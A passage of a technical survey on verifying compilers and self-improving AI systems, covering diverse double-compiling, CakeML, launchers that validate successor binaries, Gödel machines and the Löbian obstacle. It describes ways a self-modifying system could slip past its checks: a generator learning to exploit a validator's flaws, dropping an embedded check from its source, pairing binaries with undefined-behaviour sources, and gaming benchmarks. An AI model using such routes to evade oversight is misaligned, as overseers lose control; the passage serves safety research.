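David A. Wheeler's reply, *diverse double-compiling*, uses a second compiler to test whether a compiler's binary matches its source. Let A be the suspect binary, S its source and T an unrelated compiler that can compile S. The test has four steps:

1. Compile S with A, and confirm that the result is identical to A.
2. Compile S with T. Call the result B.
3. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
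4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will normally contain different instructions from A because different compilers produced them. But if T compiled S correctly, B should behave as S specifies, so its output depends only on S, not on the instructions T generated. An unaltered A should behave the same way, so C and A should be identical. If A contains Thompson's alterations, it will insert them when it compiles S but B will not, so C and A will differ.

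The test depends on several assumptions. T must not contain the same hidden alterations, although it may have other bugs if they don't affect the result. The compiler must be *deterministic*, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. If it writes the current time into each binary, for example, the comparison will fail even if there was no attack. The tester also has to trust the computer and the program that compares the files. A successful test shows that the binary matches the source, but not that the source is correct, since an ordinary bug in S will appear in both A and C.

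According to the forum discussion *Compiler reproducibility and OCaml*, Camlboot's developers used this method to confirm the integrity of version 4.07 of the OCaml compiler. A participant notes that Camlboot itself starts from a ready-made Scheme compiler or interpreter, and that the linker and the operating system could also be corrupt. An attack would have to affect both OCaml's binary and this separate starting point in a compatible way, which is much harder than corrupting only one.

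### CakeML's compilation of itself inside a prover

The CakeML project's reply avoids running a compiler binary at all. Its compiler is a mathematical function in the logic of the proof assistant HOL4, and HOL4 can work out the value of such a function by a series of proof steps. Kumar combines three theorems:

1. For every input program, the compiler function produces code that behaves as the program prescribes.
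2. A particular program, written in CakeML, computes the compiler function.
3. When the compiler function receives this program as input, its value is a particular list of low-level instructions.

The first theorem shows that the instructions behave like the CakeML program, and the second shows that this program computes the compiler function, so the instructions implement the compiler. CakeML's project page calls the result a verified binary.

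A tool writes the program in the second theorem and proves the theorem at the same time. *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification* (Myreen, 2019) shows how the tool handles a function that adds 1 to a number. The tool first proves that the CakeML expression 1 represents the integer 1 and that the variable x represents the function's argument. It uses these facts to prove that x + 1 represents their sum, and then that the complete CakeML function represents the original one. This is a form of credible compilation, since the tool supplies a new proof with each program it writes. Myreen points out that this approach removes the need for the kind of code extraction used in CompCert.

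Thompson's attack can't spread through an existing compiler binary during this process, because none is used to translate the new compiler. Kumar explains that an attacker would have to corrupt HOL4 instead. The altered prover could recognise the CakeML compiler and evaluate it wrongly, or substitute other machine code when someone exports the result. Users can guard against a corrupt prover by checking the proof with a different one, but in 2016 Kumar thought this would require better tools for exporting the proofs, because they were so large.

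The method also works for programs other than compilers. Kumar applied it to the kernel of a theorem prover, and the project later built Candle, a complete interactive prover that runs as verified machine code. The same method could turn a validator into a verified binary, as it did with FloVer's error-bound checker. For a validator like Tristan and Leroy's, this would remove the translation to Caml and the Caml compiler from the trusted base.

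Some unverified software must still be trusted. Kumar started the 2016 system with a C program of about 30 lines, and an unverified compiler and linker combined it with the proved machine code. A compromised C compiler could have altered the code at this point. For the 2023 version, Sewell and colleagues list further assumptions, including that the operating system correctly loads the program and reads some additional data from disk.

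Diverse double-compiling requires much less work than CakeML's method, and it works on unverified compilers. It is probably the better choice when the main worry is a hidden change in an existing binary. CakeML's method gives a stronger result because it also rules out bugs in the compiler's source, but it works only for programs that already have a proof.

### The processor and its model

A theorem about machine code describes a mathematical model of the processor. Kumar calls his x86-64 model naive because it covers only some of the instructions available to ordinary programs and treats memory as a single sequence of locations, without the virtual memory that operating systems provide. The 2023 version of CakeML can add new machine code while running, which on some processors requires clearing a cache of old instructions. Sewell and colleagues' model has no caches or memory permissions,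 so their proof doesn't cover the code that manages them.

The project has also extended its proofs down to the hardware design by creating a processor called Silver. Myreen's slides show its instruction set, a design written as functions in HOL4, and a version in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The tool that generates the Verilog also proves that it matches the design. Silver runs on an FPGA, a chip configurable after manufacture. Instead of a model of a commercial processor, the trusted base contains the meaning of Verilog, the tools that turn it into a circuit, and the physical chip.

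Even a perfect design does not prevent faults in individual chips. Some processor cores occasionally give wrong results without crashing or reporting an error, a problem known as *silent data corruption*. Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few such cores per several thousand machines (*Cores that don't count*, 2021). Dixit and colleagues at Meta described a core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it handled many other calculations correctly (*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, 2021). Wang and colleagues studied more than a million processors at Alibaba and found such faults in about 3.6 of every 10,000 (*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, 2023).

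Checking each output can catch errors from faulty hardware that a proof of the generator cannot. A verified compiler can still emit a wrong program if it runs on a faulty core. A validator on another machine would probably reject that program, because it checks the file the compiler produced.

The processor core running the validator may also be faulty, so a user can repeat the check on a second processor. At Alibaba's rate, about one processor in 2,800 is faulty. If the user picks two processors at random and their faults are independent, both will be faulty about once in 7.7 million times. If the user requires both to accept, a false acceptance would also require both to wrongly accept the same program. An error on only one would at worst cause a false alarm, which a third machine can help to resolve.

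Repeating the check on the same core is less useful, because the fault may depend on the particular numbers and give the same wrong answer each time. Processors from the same batch may also share a defect, so it is safer to use different models. A bug in the validator will behave the same way on every machine, so to catch one, the second check has to use a different validator or proof kernel.

Repetition takes the least computation when the validator produces a certificate, because one machine can do the long search for a proof and several others can run the small checker on the result. This protects only the verdict, since an accepted program may itself later run on a faulty core. If the program's results are important enough, it also needs to be run several times and its results compared.

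## Validating every successor a self-improving system emits

Suppose version k of a self-improving system writes the source code for version k + 1 and compiles it into a binary. A separate program, the *launcher*, gives the source and the binary to a validator that never changes, and runs the new binary only if the validator accepts it. If the validator rejects it, version k keeps running and can try again.

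### What the induction proves

Let Sₖ be the source of version k and Bₖ its binary. If the validator is sound, every Bₖ that runs behaves as Sₖ allows. The proof is a short induction:

1. The developers check B₀ against S₀ before they start the system.
2. If version k + 1 is running, the launcher started it, so the validator accepted Bₖ₊₁ as a translation of Sₖ₊₁. Since the validator is sound, Bₖ₊₁ behaves as Sₖ₊₁ allows.

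The second step requires no assumptions about version k. As long as the launcher and validator are intact, a faulty or malicious version can't pass on an unfaithful binary. This rules out Thompson's attack, which depends on a binary that does something its source doesn't specify.

The argument is weaker if the check is part of the system's own code, because every source Sₖ then has to include it. The validator only compares a binary with its source, so it would accept a faithful binary of a source that left the check out, and the argument would no longer cover later versions. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related scheme that avoids this problem by putting the evaluator, its test data and the record of past attempts in a protected layer that the system can't edit.

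Even with a protected launcher, the induction doesn't show that any of the sources are good. If S₅ sends every file it reads to an outside server, the validator should accept a binary that does the same, because it is faithful to S₅, and reject one that doesn't send the files.

Undefined behaviour leaves another gap, because the same system now writes both the source and the target. Every binary refines a C program that always begins with a signed overflow, so the system could get any binary accepted by pairing it with such a source. The launcher should also require a proof that the source has no undefined behaviour, or accept only sources written in a language that has none.

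*Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) describes a working system with some of these features. Language-model agents wrote its translators between programming languages and logics, and no human reviewed the code for semantic correctness. For most translators, the system can run a program and its translation on the same inputs and compare them step by step. This comparison assumes that the interpreters running the two programs follow the language definitions. The step that compiles C with gcc has no such comparison. People still decide which new translators to add.

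### Recompiling a system and redesigning it

The launcher could compare a new binary with something other than its own source.

| Compared with | What may change | What may pass despite being bad |
|---|---|---|
| Its own source | Anything, because the source is new too | A faithful binary of a harmful source |
| The previous version | Speed, memory use and the arrangement of the code | Any fault the previous version already had |
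| A fixed specification | Whatever the specification leaves open | Any harm the specification doesn't exclude |

Comparing each version with the previous one suits *recompilation*, in which the system rebuilds the same program with a better optimiser, because the program's behaviour should stay the same. Refinement is transitive, so after a thousand validated recompilations the binary still does only what the original source allowed.

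A *redesign* is supposed to change the system's behaviour. If version k solves 20 per cent of its tasks and version k + 1 solves 50 per cent, the two give different answers, and a validator that required equivalence would reject the new version because of its improvement. Even a compiler with a better optimiser isn't equivalent to the old compiler, because it emits different instructions for the same input.

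The remedy is to require every version to refine one fixed specification that is loose enough to allow improvements. For a compiler, the specification is that each program it emits must behave as its source code requires. The old and new compilers can both satisfy this, no matter how much their output differs.

Such a specification is available for compilers because their inputs and outputs are programs in languages that can have exact semantics. Good conduct in general has no comparable definition. For example, whether an answer misleads someone depends on what that person believes and on facts about the world. Developers can specify parts of good conduct, such as never writing outside a certain folder or never opening a network connection, and a validator can check those. But a system that meets both conditions can still give harmful advice.

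### Chlipala's self-compiling compiler

*Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (Adam Chlipala, 2026) proposes the compiler as a test problem for safe self-improvement. The challenge is to build a compiler that can compile itself, uses large-scale parallel computing to find better code, and has a proof covering its results and other important properties, such as timing. Chlipala chose compilers because programmers have used them to improve those same compilers for decades, and because their correctness condition is unusually clear.

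His induction starts from a proof about the compiler instead of a separate validator. The proof shows that every program the first compiler emits behaves like its source. When the compiler compiles its own source, the result behaves like that source, so it is also a correct compiler. The same argument applies to each later compilation. CakeML can compile itself in this way, but CompCert can't, because it compiles C and is written in Rocq's language. Fiat Cryptography compiles only part of Rocq's language, which isn't enough to compile its own code.

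Repeatedly compiling a deterministic compiler from the same source soon stops improving it. The first and second compilers produced this way both behave as the source prescribes, so they produce the same output when they compile that source, and the third compiler is identical to the second. Further gains require new source code or a time-limited search, which a faster compiler can take further.

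Chlipala's challenge includes such a search, spread over many parallel threads, and he says that existing verified compilers have little search or parallelism. This may be a reason to use a verified validator inside the compiler, as CompCert does for register allocation, so that the proof needn't cover the search or its threads.

Chlipala warns that a compiler can leak secrets even when its results are proved correct. His first example is an email server that may list messages in any order. It could order an employee's messages according to what is in the boss's inbox and still meet its specification. A compiler that serves many customers has the same freedom, because each source program has many correct translations. If a program has 1,000 pairs of instructions that could go in either order, the compiler could use those choices to encode 1,000 bits of another customer's code. A validator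 that compares one source with one target would accept any of these orderings.

Timing can also reveal secrets. The server might always give the same answer but take longer when the boss has more messages. Even if the total time is the same, a spy who rents space on the same cloud machine may learn something from the order in which the server writes to memory.

To address both problems, Chlipala suggests a menu of deterministic behaviours, each acceptable in itself. The system picks one, and secret data must not influence its choice. He and his colleagues have used a similar rule to prove that compilers don't introduce timing leaks. He also imagines a more general system whose menu contains only options that respect human rights, but he doesn't explain how anyone would show that they do.

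### Gödel machines and their successors

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, first proposed in 2003, must prove that a new program is beneficial before switching to it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the machine's initial software as a problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a new program now will bring more *utility*, a numerical measure of success, than continuing to search. If it finds one, the new program takes over and may rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher. The comparison with further search matters because a small gain now could prevent a larger one later.

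A translation validator would accept a faithful binary of a useless program, but a Gödel machine should reject it. However, the Gödel machine's proof requires a formal model of the environment as well as the code, which Wu and colleagues identify as the main practical difficulty for systems that learn. The proof is also only as good as its measure of success, because it shows improvement relative to a stated utility (*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, 2026).

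Two systems from 2025 kept the Godel machine name but replaced the proof with tests. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code but not its underlying language model. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it. The system then runs the new agent on a coding benchmark and keeps it in the archive if it compiles and can still edit code. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on part of SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks.

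The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), chooses agents by estimating how well all their descendants will do, rather than by their current score. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision* explains that a high-scoring agent may produce weak descendants, while a lower-scoring one may start a better line. With GPT-5-mini as its language model, the system solved 61.4 per cent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It too changes the code around the language model, not the model itself.

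These results show that an agent can improve its own code without proofs, at least as measured by benchmarks. A translation validator would add little protection because the risky changes are in the source. It would be more useful to check each new agent against a fixed specification of what it must never do, and use the benchmark to measure the benefit.

### The risk of one bad successor

Suppose that the validator is slightly unsound, and each generation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of putting a wrong binary into service. If the generations are independent, the chance of at least one wrong binary in 10,000 generations is

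1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. Reducing this to 1 per cent would require a rate of about one in a million per generation.

The risk is higher if the generator searches for outputs that the validator accepts. Suppose 99 per cent of its candidates are wrong, and the validator accepts every correct candidate and 1 in 10,000 of the wrong ones. Out of a million candidates, it accepts 10,000 correct ones and 99 wrong ones. About 1 per cent of the accepted successors are therefore wrong, a hundred times the validator's error rate.

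A generator that learns from the validator's verdicts can find a flaw in the validator and then exploit it every time. Keeping the validator's code secret helps only for a while because, as *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) points out, a generator can learn to predict a hidden validator from its decisions. A soundness proof like Tristan and Leroy's protects against this kind of exploitation unless the generator finds an error in the trusted base.

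For gates that rely on tests, Wu and colleagues control the total risk with an error budget. They fix a limit δ on the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement, and allow attempt k an error probability of at most

δ / (k × (k + 1))

These amounts add up to no more than δ, however many attempts there are. With δ = 5 per cent, the first attempt gets 2.5 per cent and the hundredth about 0.0005 per cent. The attempts don't have to be independent, but each test must remain valid given everything that happened before it.

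Later attempts therefore need more evidence. Suppose a candidate is better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the test should detect this nine times out of ten. According to one of the paper's formulas, about 59,000 fresh comparisons are enough on the first attempt and about 126,000 on the hundredth. In one of the paper's simulations, a less careful gate, which made only eight comparisons per candidate, accepted at least one non-improvement within 40 rounds in 76.5 per cent of runs.

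### Small changes that add up

A chain of successors can also go wrong without any false acceptance. Suppose that the validator lets each version's numerical results differ from its predecessor's by up to 0.000001. After 1,000 generations, they may differ from the original results by

1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001

although every check was correct. If the validator compares each version with the same fixed reference instead, version 1,000 is still within 0.000001 of that reference. Exact refinement doesn't have this problem, because its tolerance is zero.

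Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on a similar decline, called *bio-creep*, in medical prediction models. It can happen when regulators approve any update that is not much worse than the last approved version. If each update may lose 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, 100 updates could lose 10 points. Comparing each update with the previous version is safe if the update must be strictly better on a measure that never changes, as Wu and colleagues require.

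The fixed measure also has to capture what the developers want. Moser and colleagues construct a chain in which every update raises a benchmark score but lowers the true score. The benchmark has a time limit, so it doesn't count tasks that the system solves slowly. With ten tasks, the chain goes as follows.

| Version | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Failed | Benchmark score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
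| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow task fast and breaks another slow one. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the broken tasks. A validator that unrolls loops only up to a fixed bound can similarly miss errors that occur in later iterations.

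### Do the impossibility results apply?

Several 2026 papers present limits on any automatic check of a self-improving system. The main question for this scheme is whether those limits still hold when a validator may refuse.

Moser and colleagues prove that no program that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else. They give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. The current version scores 0. For any gate, they then construct a candidate that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

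- If the gate accepts the candidate, it outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better.
- If the gate rejects the candidate, it outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

A sound validator rejects this candidate and misses the improvement. The loss is small here because a one-line program that outputs 1 scores just as well and is easy to check. Moser and colleagues agree that a gate can be sound if it is allowed to miss improvements, and give the Gödel machine as an example. They also show that such a gate must miss infinitely many improvements, so a system that uses one may stop improving while better successors still exist.

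Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe from a few measured features. Safe and unsafe changes overlap in these features, so a stricter gate also rejects more safe changes. In one example, the gate's false-acceptance probabilities over a million steps may add up to at most 1. The best classifier's probabilities of accepting a safe change then add up to only about 87, compared with 500,000 for a sound verifier that accepts half of the safe changes.

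This difference depends more on what the gate can observe than on the distinction Scrivens draws between classification and proof. The verifier in the paper examines all the parameters and accepts only a region that contains no unsafe changes, so that region has no overlap and the theorem's assumption doesn't hold there. A translation validator avoids the limit for the same reason, since it reads the whole program and accepts only pairs for which it has a proof.

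Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues more broadly that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. One argument is that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the system's next change. But the launcher only needs an answer for the next version, which exists as a file before it runs, so the validator can examine that file and reject it if it can't find a proof. Gumbau Mezquita considers halting the system for a new check after each change, but objects that the check isn't guaranteed to be correct in general. For translation, the validator's soundness proof guarantees that the check is correct whenever the validator accepts.

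The paper also argues that if a check accepts any system that behaves well on a finite set of inputs, a system can pass it and still behave badly on all other inputs. This is a fair criticism of testing, but Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every check that finishes in finite time, arguing that no algorithm can observe infinitely many behaviours one by one. But a validator can reason about the code instead. In Necula's loop example, five finite checks covered any number of iterations.

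Gumbau Mezquita also considers checks that sometimes reject a system whose observed behaviour was entirely good, and concludes that they provide no basis for trust. A validator that rejects every binary that comes without a proof is a check of this kind. However, its false alarms deprive the system of some improvements without making the accepted binaries any less reliable.

### When the successor is mostly learned weights

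Most of the behaviour of a system built on a neural network comes from the network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A validator can check the translation of the program that does arithmetic with them against its source, within an error bound if necessary. If the system stores the weights in a less precise format, a checker can recompute each rounded value. The launcher can also confirm that the weights it loads are the ones people tested.

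None of these checks shows what the weights make the system do. Weights have no source that specifies their behaviour the way a C program specifies a binary's. The training program does have a source, but a faithful translation of it guarantees only that training follows the stated procedure, which may still produce a model that behaves badly.

A checker can sometimes prove that new weights are close enough to the old ones to keep a particular property. Scrivens does this with a safety margin m and a limit L on how much the safety measure can change per unit of distance between two sets of weights. If the new weights are less than m / L away from the old ones, the safety measure changes by less than the margin.

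The paper tests this on GPT-2, a small language model, with 147,456 adjustable parameters added to it. Safety here means that the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stays below twice its original value of 16.3. The margin is therefore 16.3. With L at 0.168, the formula gives a distance of about 97, but Scrivens limits it to 2.53. All 50 random changes within 2.53 were safe, compared with 92 of 100 beyond it.

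This is much weaker than a proof about a compiler's output. Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five, so the guarantee fails if some untested direction is much worse. Training could find such a direction, since it doesn't move at random. The paper proves limits only for up to 17,408 parameters. A model with low perplexity can still give harmful answers.

Requiring every version to stay close to the original weights limits how far the system can improve. If each accepted version instead becomes the new reference, the checker has to measure the margin again each time, because otherwise small changes could add up to a large one.

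When no proof is available, a successor can still be given a statistical certificate for exactly what its tests support. Wu and colleagues tried this on an image classifier. They froze each candidate's weights before testing it on fresh random draws from a fixed pool of images. The first candidate passed and replaced the existing model, but the next, trained from the first, failed. The certificate covers only the accuracy of one set of weights on that pool, not other images or the training procedure, which could produce worse weights the next time it runs.

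## When a successor replaces the checker or its logic

The launcher's guarantee depends on a validator that never changes, but a self-improving system may have good reasons to replace it. Checking can take much longer than generating, as it often did in Axon, so a faster checker would shorten every cycle. An old validator will also reject more and more correct successors if it has no rules for their new optimisations. Some true statements about programs can't be proved in a given logic but can be proved in a stronger one.

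The induction for a fixed validator used one soundness proof for every version. If the validator can change, version k + 1 is guaranteed to be faithful only if the validator that checked it is sound, and an earlier version may have written that validator. Checking the validator's binary against its source doesn't show that the validator is sound, because a binary can faithfully implement a validator that accepts everything.

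The natural fix is to let a new validator take over only after the current one has accepted a proof that the new one is sound. If the current validator accepts only true statements, the new one is sound, and so is each later validator approved the same way. This reasoning is valid, but in one important case the required proof doesn't exist.

### Löb's theorem

The problem arises when both validators accept any proof in the same general-purpose logic. Let L be a formal system, with a language for statements, some axioms, and rules for deriving further statements. Suppose L is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, and can express basic arithmetic. L can then describe its own proofs, because a proof is a finite list of symbols that a program can check. The logics of Lean, Rocq and HOL4 are strong enough for this.

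Anyone who trusts L believes that if L proves a statement P, then P is true. This belief is called a *reflection principle*. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits when L can prove it:

If L proves "if L proves P, then P", then L proves P.

So L can prove that a proof of P would be reliable only when it can prove P anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

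1. Suppose that L proves "if L proves P, then P".
2. Add "P is false" to L as an axiom, and call the result M. M then proves that L does not prove P.
3. If L does not prove P, adding "P is false" to L cannot cause a contradiction. M can follow this argument too, so M proves that M is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, M must be inconsistent.
5. "P is false" therefore contradicts L's axioms, which means that L proves P.

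### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, apply the theorem to agents that build very similar agents, in a repeating pattern like tiles. Suppose that a parent and its successor both take an action only after finding a proof in L that the action is safe. Before building the successor, the parent has to prove that everything the successor will do is safe. The obvious argument is:

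1. The successor's code allows an action only after the successor has found a proof in L that the action is safe.
2. So L proves that every action the successor takes is safe.
3. If L proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
4. So every action the successor takes is safe.

The parent can establish the first two lines by analysing the successor's code. The third is a reflection principle, and the parent needs it for every possible action because it doesn't know which ones the successor will choose. By Löb's theorem, L can prove the principle for an action only if it can already prove that action safe. To prove it for every action, L would have to prove every action safe, including deleting every file. The parent therefore can't approve a successor that works exactly as it does, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

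In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares show that the obstacle also affects Gödel machines. A Gödel machine can't prove that another one using the same logic is consistent, so it can't justify switching to it. It also can't prove that a proposed change is strictly better than staying as it is, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent, and an inconsistent machine could approve any action, including the best one.

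Adding an axiom that whatever L proves is true gives a stronger system that can prove that L's theorems are true but still can't do the same for its own, so the obstacle remains. A system with an axiom that whatever it proves is true, including anything it proves with that axiom, would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger of such an axiom with the *procrastination paradox*. An agent's goal is for somebody to press a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its code unchanged. With the axiom, it can argue that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find a proof that the button will still get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait. Every later version reaches the same conclusion, and nobody ever presses the button. Without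 the axiom, the agent can't justify waiting, so it presses the button immediately. A good solution to the obstacle has to avoid this paradox.

### What checking a finished binary avoids

A launcher that validates translations doesn't need a reflection principle, because for each successor it only has to check a finished proof about one source and one binary. The people who set up the launcher believe the result because they trust the logic, but the launcher never has to prove that their trust is justified.

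Some proofs avoid the obstacle and still cover all later checks. Tristan and Leroy proved in Coq that every translation their validator accepts is correct. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the validator doesn't accept everything Coq can prove. It uses a few fixed rules for comparing instructions, and Coq can prove those rules sound. A self-improving system could therefore repeatedly replace its special-purpose validator with a better one and prove each new one sound.

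The obstacle returns when the new validator accepts any proof in the same logic used to approve the validator. Trivet, for example, accepts an LLVM optimisation if there is a Lean proof that it is correct. Lean can check each of these proofs, but it can't prove in advance that every optimisation with a Lean proof is correct. A parent that used Lean to approve a successor containing such a checker would have to prove that statement.

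Fallenstein and Soares add that a self-improving agent may have to reason about "an even more powerful variant" of itself. A parent usually can't work out what a more capable successor will decide, since otherwise it could make those decisions itself. So it has to argue in general terms, for instance that the successor will do only what it has proved safe, and that argument again depends on the reflection principle.

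Checking a finished binary solves part of this problem. A simple validator can check the work of a much more capable generator, especially if the generator supplies the proof. Suppose a successor must never write outside a certain folder, and its code tests every path before writing. A validator can prove that the successor obeys the rule without predicting what it will write.

The check is less useful when safety depends on decisions that the successor will reach later by reasoning. Suppose the successor may delete a file once it has proved that nobody needs that file. Its binary contains the procedure for deciding, but not the decisions. A validator can prove that the successor always finds a proof before deleting a file. But the validator would again have to assume that whatever the successor proves is true in order to conclude that it never deletes a file somebody needs.

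One way around this is to make the successor submit each deletion, with its proof, to a checker outside its control. That checker, like the launcher, handles one finished proof at a time. But every deletion then has to wait for a check, and the successor can't be allowed to replace the checker.

### Keeping one formal system for the whole history

A reader of Chlipala's proposal for a self-compiling compiler told him that safe self-improvement would have to solve the Löbian obstacle. Chlipala replied that the developers can choose one formal system at the start and keep it. The system consists of a syntax for formulas and proofs and an algorithm for checking proofs. Each new program comes with a proof in this system, or at least a proof that such a proof exists. No version has to introduce a new formal system or prove one consistent.

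This works because "L proves P" and "P is true" are different statements. "L proves P" means that some list of steps follows L's rules and ends in P, while P itself may be about what a program does when it runs. L can often prove that whenever a new checker accepts P, a proof of P exists in L, but it can't prove in general that P is then true. In Chlipala's scheme, the people who choose L make that last inference themselves, when they decide that its axioms are true and its rules reliable.

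A chain of versions can then change its checker safely. Suppose that each version must satisfy a condition C with two parts:

- The version never writes outside its folder.
- It hands over control only to a version for which L has a proof of C.

C refers to itself, but formal systems have a standard way to write such conditions. L can prove C for a particular version from its code, because the second part requires only that a proof exists. Suppose L has a proof of C for version 0. Anyone who trusts L can conclude that version 0 satisfies C. So L also has a proof of C for version 1, which therefore satisfies C too, and so on. People who trust L can thus conclude that no version ever writes outside the folder. L generally can't prove this in advance for the whole chain, although it can prove C for each version as it appears.

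A disadvantage is that the limits of L become permanent, so the system has to reject a safe successor if it can't be proved safe in L. This probably matters little for compilers, since CompCert and CakeML both have correctness proofs in existing general-purpose logics. An error in the original specification is a bigger risk, because every successor could satisfy the faulty version. The proof checker can still change, as long as it accepts only what is provable in L.

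### How Milawa replaces its own checker

Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe a working system that does this. Milawa is a theorem prover written in the programming language Lisp. Its kernel has 1,700 lines, of which the first 800 define a proof checker that knows only the basic rules of Milawa's logic. Even turning "A or B" into "B or A" takes three lines:

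1. A or B (given).
2. Not A, or A (an axiom for any statement A).
3. B or A (from the first two lines, by a rule called *cut*).

The proofs needed to justify Milawa's more powerful methods became too large to be practical when written entirely in such small steps. Milawa therefore has a command called *switch*, which replaces the checker with one that accepts bigger steps. A new checker might accept the change from "A or B" to "B or A" as a single step.

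Before the kernel allows a switch, the user must prove a *fidelity claim*:

If the new checker accepts a proof of P, then there is a proof of P that the original checker accepts.

To prove this for the example, the developers write a function that takes any proof of "A or B" and adds the missing lines. They then prove that the result always ends in "B or A" and that the original checker always accepts it. The new checker doesn't have to run this function when it checks a proof, because it is enough to know that the long proof exists.

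Löb's theorem doesn't rule out a proof of the fidelity claim, because the claim compares two checkers and doesn't involve truth. The new checker can't prove anything the original couldn't, but its proofs can be much shorter.

Milawa goes from Level 1, the original checker, to Level 11. Level 2 accepts simple derived rules such as the one above, and a single step at Level 11 can apply a series of proof methods. At each switch, the current checker checks the proof of the fidelity claim, so the proof can use the shortcuts already available. But the claim always refers to the original checker, so the logic can't gradually drift from the original as the levels increase.

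According to *Milawa*, the project's web page, the finished prover also finds the proofs that justify the earlier levels, which is why its developer calls it "self-verifying". The prover only searches for these proofs and the original checker checks them, so the process isn't circular. That checker is short enough for people to review by hand.

A fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the kernel runs a Lisp program. If the two differed, the claim might not apply to the checker in use. Milawa's logic is very close to Lisp, so the kernel creates both from the same definition, and it stops users from redefining its own functions. The system that runs the Lisp code must also be correct. Davis and Myreen therefore used HOL4 to prove three things:

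1. Milawa's logic proves only true statements.
2. The kernel's source code follows that logic.
3. Jitawa, a Lisp system that they built to run Milawa, executes the source code correctly.

Together, these results show that Milawa can never prove a false statement when it runs on Jitawa, however often users replace the checker. Jitawa may still stop with an error message, for example if it runs out of memory. Jitawa consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code and an unverified 200-line C program that allocates memory. The theorem also assumes that the operating system and hardware work, and that the model of the x86 processor is accurate.

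The proofs for all the levels fill a 4-gigabyte file. Myreen and Davis (2016), in *A Verified Lisp Implementation for A Verified Theorem Prover*, report that checking it took 16 hours on an ordinary Lisp system and 128 hours on Jitawa, whose compiler does almost no optimisation. The proofs need checking only once for each set of checkers, so the time may be worthwhile if many later proofs benefit.

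### Proving a logic sound

The first of Davis and Myreen's three results is that whatever Milawa's logic proves is true, which Milawa can't prove for itself. But they proved this in HOL4, so users now have to trust HOL4's logic. Kumar considers whether a theorem prover could verify itself instead, and proposes this as a benchmark for provers, much as self-compilation is for compilers. He used HOL4 to describe its own logic, higher-order logic (HOL), and proved the logic's rules sound. He then used CakeML to turn a kernel for this logic into verified machine code.

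The argument needs an assumption that HOL can't prove, because otherwise HOL would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that Kumar assumed the existence of a model of set theory within HOL, meaning a collection of objects that satisfies the theory's axioms. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) derives such a model from a more familiar assumption, that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists.

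A cardinal is the size of a set. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is larger than the size of the set of whole numbers, and can't be reached by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists often study the assumption that such a cardinal exists, but they can't derive it from the usual axioms of set theory if those axioms are consistent. Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that this assumption is stronger than a model of HOL requires.

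They use the assumption to prove reflection principles in HOL4. They call HOL4's own logic the *outer* HOL, and the copy of HOL described within it the *inner* HOL. For a given statement P, the argument has three steps:

1. If the inner HOL proves P, then P is true in every model of the inner HOL.
2. The large cardinal provides a particular model in which the symbols in P mean the same as they do in the outer HOL.
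3. P is therefore true in the outer HOL.

The software can produce this theorem for almost any P, even a false one. If P is false, the theorem shows that P has no proof in the inner HOL.

This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because proofs in the outer HOL can use the large cardinal assumption, while proofs in the inner HOL can use only the ordinary axioms. A parent could therefore use this principle to approve a successor whose logic is weaker than its own, but not one whose logic includes the same assumption.

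### Allowing every successor to change the mechanism

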